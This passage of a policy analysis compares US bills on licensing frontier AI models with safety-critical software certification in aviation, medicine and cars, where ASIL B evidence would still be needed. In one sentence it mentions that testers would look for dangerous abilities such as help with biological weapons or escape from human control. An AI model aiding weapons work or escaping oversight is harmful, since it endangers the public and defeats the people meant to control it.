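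Support for regulation is broader than support for either bill. A coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate on 16 September, before the MONITOR and SAFE texts appeared. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), it asks for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and no weakening of state laws. The SAFE draft matches these demands most closely. Schiff wrote in September that he found the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies promising (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

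The main objection to government-set standards comes from people who prefer a market of private verifiers. A supporter of the July version of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by Capitol Releases, argued that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". This is a serious point because AI changes quickly. But verifiers who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, so the system would depend heavily on how strictly the government licensed them. The party split also matters, since only the SAFE draft has a Republican sponsor. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not joined the revised one.

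### A licence to release is a different finding

All of these proposals concern whether a company may release a model. Certifying safety-critical software means assessing whether a product is fit for a particular job, and a model could be approved for release without anyone having made that assessment.

The two also cover different harms. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, defines catastrophic risk partly by size, as a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If a systematic fault in a medical product's model seriously injured 1,000 patients, one at a time, in different hospitals, no single incident would reach the threshold. For a certifier of medical software, one foreseeable death is enough to put the product in the highest safety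 class.

A licence would not include an assurance level either, and the bills do not require traceability from requirements to code. Testers would look for dangerous abilities and behaviour, such as help with biological weapons or escape from human control. This approach suits a general-purpose model, because nobody can write requirements for every use. Aviation has no equivalent, because aircraft software does not pose these risks.

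A pedestrian detector with a few million parameters is far too small to count as a frontier model, so it would not need a licence under these proposals, but it may still need ASIL B evidence before a carmaker can use it. A carmaker that built its braking on a licensed frontier model would still have to produce all the evidence for the brakes.
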